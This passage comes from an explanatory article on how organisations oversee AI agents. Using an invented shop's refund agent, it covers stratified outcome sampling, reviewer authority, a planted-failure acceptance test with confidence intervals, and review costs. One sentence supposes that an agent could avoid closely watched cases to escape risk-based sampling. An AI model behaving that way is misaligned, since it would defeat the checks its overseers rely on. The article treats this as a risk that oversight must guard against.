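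| Group | Runs | Checked | Failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several items or payments | 1,000 | 200 | 12 | 60 |
| All other runs | 9,000 | 300 | 1 | 30 |

To estimate the total, the shop multiplies each group's size by the failure rate in its sample:

```
1,000 × (12 / 200) + 9,000 × (1 / 300) = 60 + 30 = 90
```

That is a failure rate of 0.9%. A manager who divided the 13 failures by the 500 checks would get 2.6%, nearly three times too high, because the risky runs make up 40% of the checks but only 10% of the work.

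The estimate of 30 failures in the second row is very uncertain, because one failure in 300 checks is compatible with anything from about 1 to 165 failures among the 9,000 runs. But without that sample, the shop would know nothing about most of its agent's work, and it would never learn that its idea of a risky run was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also see it as possible that an agent would avoid closely watched cases, and such an agent would be harder to catch with a risk-based sample alone.

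### What the organisation has to supply

A reviewer also needs time, authority, expertise and access to records. Passi and Singh's recommendations are for builders, who make agents, and deployers, who put them into use.

They want deployers to decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun, or contest a result before anyone relies on it. Deployers should also define what counts as an incident, including an acceptable result reached by an unacceptable method. Contracts that grant audit rights should specify how long the vendor keeps its logs, so that a buyer doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill after a failure.

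Passi and Singh didn't measure how many failures these steps catch, but other evidence makes some of them plausible. For instance, advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners, and people who caught defects spent longer on the task. The case for authority is mostly logical, since a correct flag doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In 31% of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error.

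The evidence is less encouraging for one recommendation to builders, letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. The redesigned trace for the web agent worked similarly, and reviewers did not catch more errors with it. The test was small, but it is a reason to measure such a feature's effect before paying for it.

Passi and Singh also advise builders to show a few useful cues instead of everything the agent did. In the laboratory they studied, a researcher named Ryo checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of a left and a right leg. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something has gone wrong. The check takes seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. It can also miss errors. If the agent confuses a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one, every label can shift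 by one video frame while the plot still looks right.

A similar cue for the shop would be a list of orders where the refund exceeds the value of the returned goods. This would expose the coffee machine refund at once, but not the television refund, because that customer returned $600 worth of goods. The shop would still need to compare large returns with its approval queue.

### An acceptance test

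A buyer can test its own agent, dashboard and reviewers together before relying on them. The shop could do it like this:

1. **List the failures that matter.** The shop chooses wrong items, split payments and refunds that the agent reports but never sends.
2. **Create 60 of them, 20 of each kind.** Staff stage the failures in a test copy of the order system, so that the usual software has to log and display them. Editing old logs is cheaper, but it skips the question of whether the log would have recorded the failure at all.
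3. **Keep the list away from the reviewers.** Someone outside the team holds it and removes the staged refunds from the shop's accounts afterwards. The reviewers know that the shop plants failures, but not when or which.
4. **Mix the failures with a normal month's runs.** Sixty among 10,000 keeps them rare. A test with 60 bad runs and 60 good ones would probably overstate the detection rate.
5. **Compare reviewers with and without the dashboard.** The shop assigns reviewers to two groups at random and gives both the same hours and their usual other work. One group has the dashboard, and the other has the raw logs, order records and complaints that staff used before.
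6. **Count catches strictly.** A catch counts only if the reviewer says what went wrong early enough for someone to limit the harm. The shop also counts false alarms, because a reviewer who flags every run will catch all 60 failures.
7. **Ask about confidence before revealing the answers.** Each reviewer estimates what percentage of the failures they found.

If the dashboard can't mix staged and live runs, the shop can run the test on a copy of the dashboard, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably catch more failures than usual. If there are very few reviewers, each can work both with and without the dashboard, on different failures each time. Half of them can start with the dashboard and the other half without it.

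Suppose that the group with the dashboard catches 24 of the 60. The detection rate is 40%, but another 60 failures might have given a different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, shows how far off the figure could be:

```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the observed rate (0.4), n is the number of failures (60), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 29% to 53%. The formula treats every catch as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if one reviewer's habits determine many of the outcomes.

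### How to read the results

In this invented comparison, the group without the dashboard catches 15 of the 60 failures (25%) and believes it caught 30%. The table shows four possible results for the group with the dashboard.

| Failures caught with the dashboard | Share the reviewers believe they caught | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 39 (65%) | 65% | Better oversight, with confidence to match |
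| 24 (40%) | 40% | Perhaps a modest improvement, and reviewers who know its limits |
| 24 (40%) | 80% | Perhaps a modest improvement, with confidence far ahead of it |
| 16 (27%) | 75% | False reassurance |

The "perhaps" is necessary because 60 failures are too few to measure a modest improvement. The rise from 15 to 24 catches is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 32, so the dashboard may have made no difference. The rise from 15 to 39 is clear evidence of a benefit, at 40 points with an interval from about 24 to 56. The shop would need about 150 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 25% to 40%.

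Reviewers can also miss every failure of one type without the total showing it. The 24 catches might be all 20 wrong items, 4 of the missing refunds and none of the split payments. Twenty failures are too few to prove that reviewers never catch split payments, but missing all 20 is a good reason to build a specific check for them before the agent goes live.

No single detection rate is good enough for every buyer. If an agent fails silently 100 times a month and each failure costs $100, a 40% detection rate leaves 60 undetected failures and a $6,000 loss. A shop might accept that, but a company whose agent rejects job applicants should probably not accept 60 wrongful rejections a month. The measured rate can also become outdated, because a new model or a redesigned dashboard can change both the failures and the reviewers' chance of seeing them.

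### Does this much review cancel the savings?

Passi and Singh acknowledge that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. The shop's agent would lose all of it. If reviewing each of the 10,000 monthly sessions took four minutes of staff time at $36 an hour, review would cost $24,000 a month.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work the agent saves each month | 667 | $24,000 |
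| Reading every trace, at five minutes each | 833 | $30,000 |
| 500 outcome checks a month, at five minutes each | 42 | $1,500 |
| One acceptance test, including preparation | 150 | $5,400 |

The objection is correct that reading everything takes longer than doing the work by hand. But the monthly outcome checks use about 6% of the savings, and each acceptance test the shop runs uses less than a quarter of one month's savings. The figure of 150 hours for a test is a guess, and the first one could easily take twice as long.

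Checking a random sample uses up a larger share of a small buyer's savings. The sample's precision depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on how many runs it comes from, so a shop with 1,000 sessions a month needs nearly as many checks as one with 100,000. The smaller shop's agent would save $2,400 a month, and the same 500 checks would cost more than 60% of that. The shop might do better to let the agent prepare every refund and have a person approve the few large ones, with a hard limit in the payment system on the total paid per order.

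Vendors could reduce the work for everyone by building planted failures into their products, as the makers of airport scanners do. A small shop could then use a shared library of common failures and write only the ones that depend on its own rules, such as the $200 limit.
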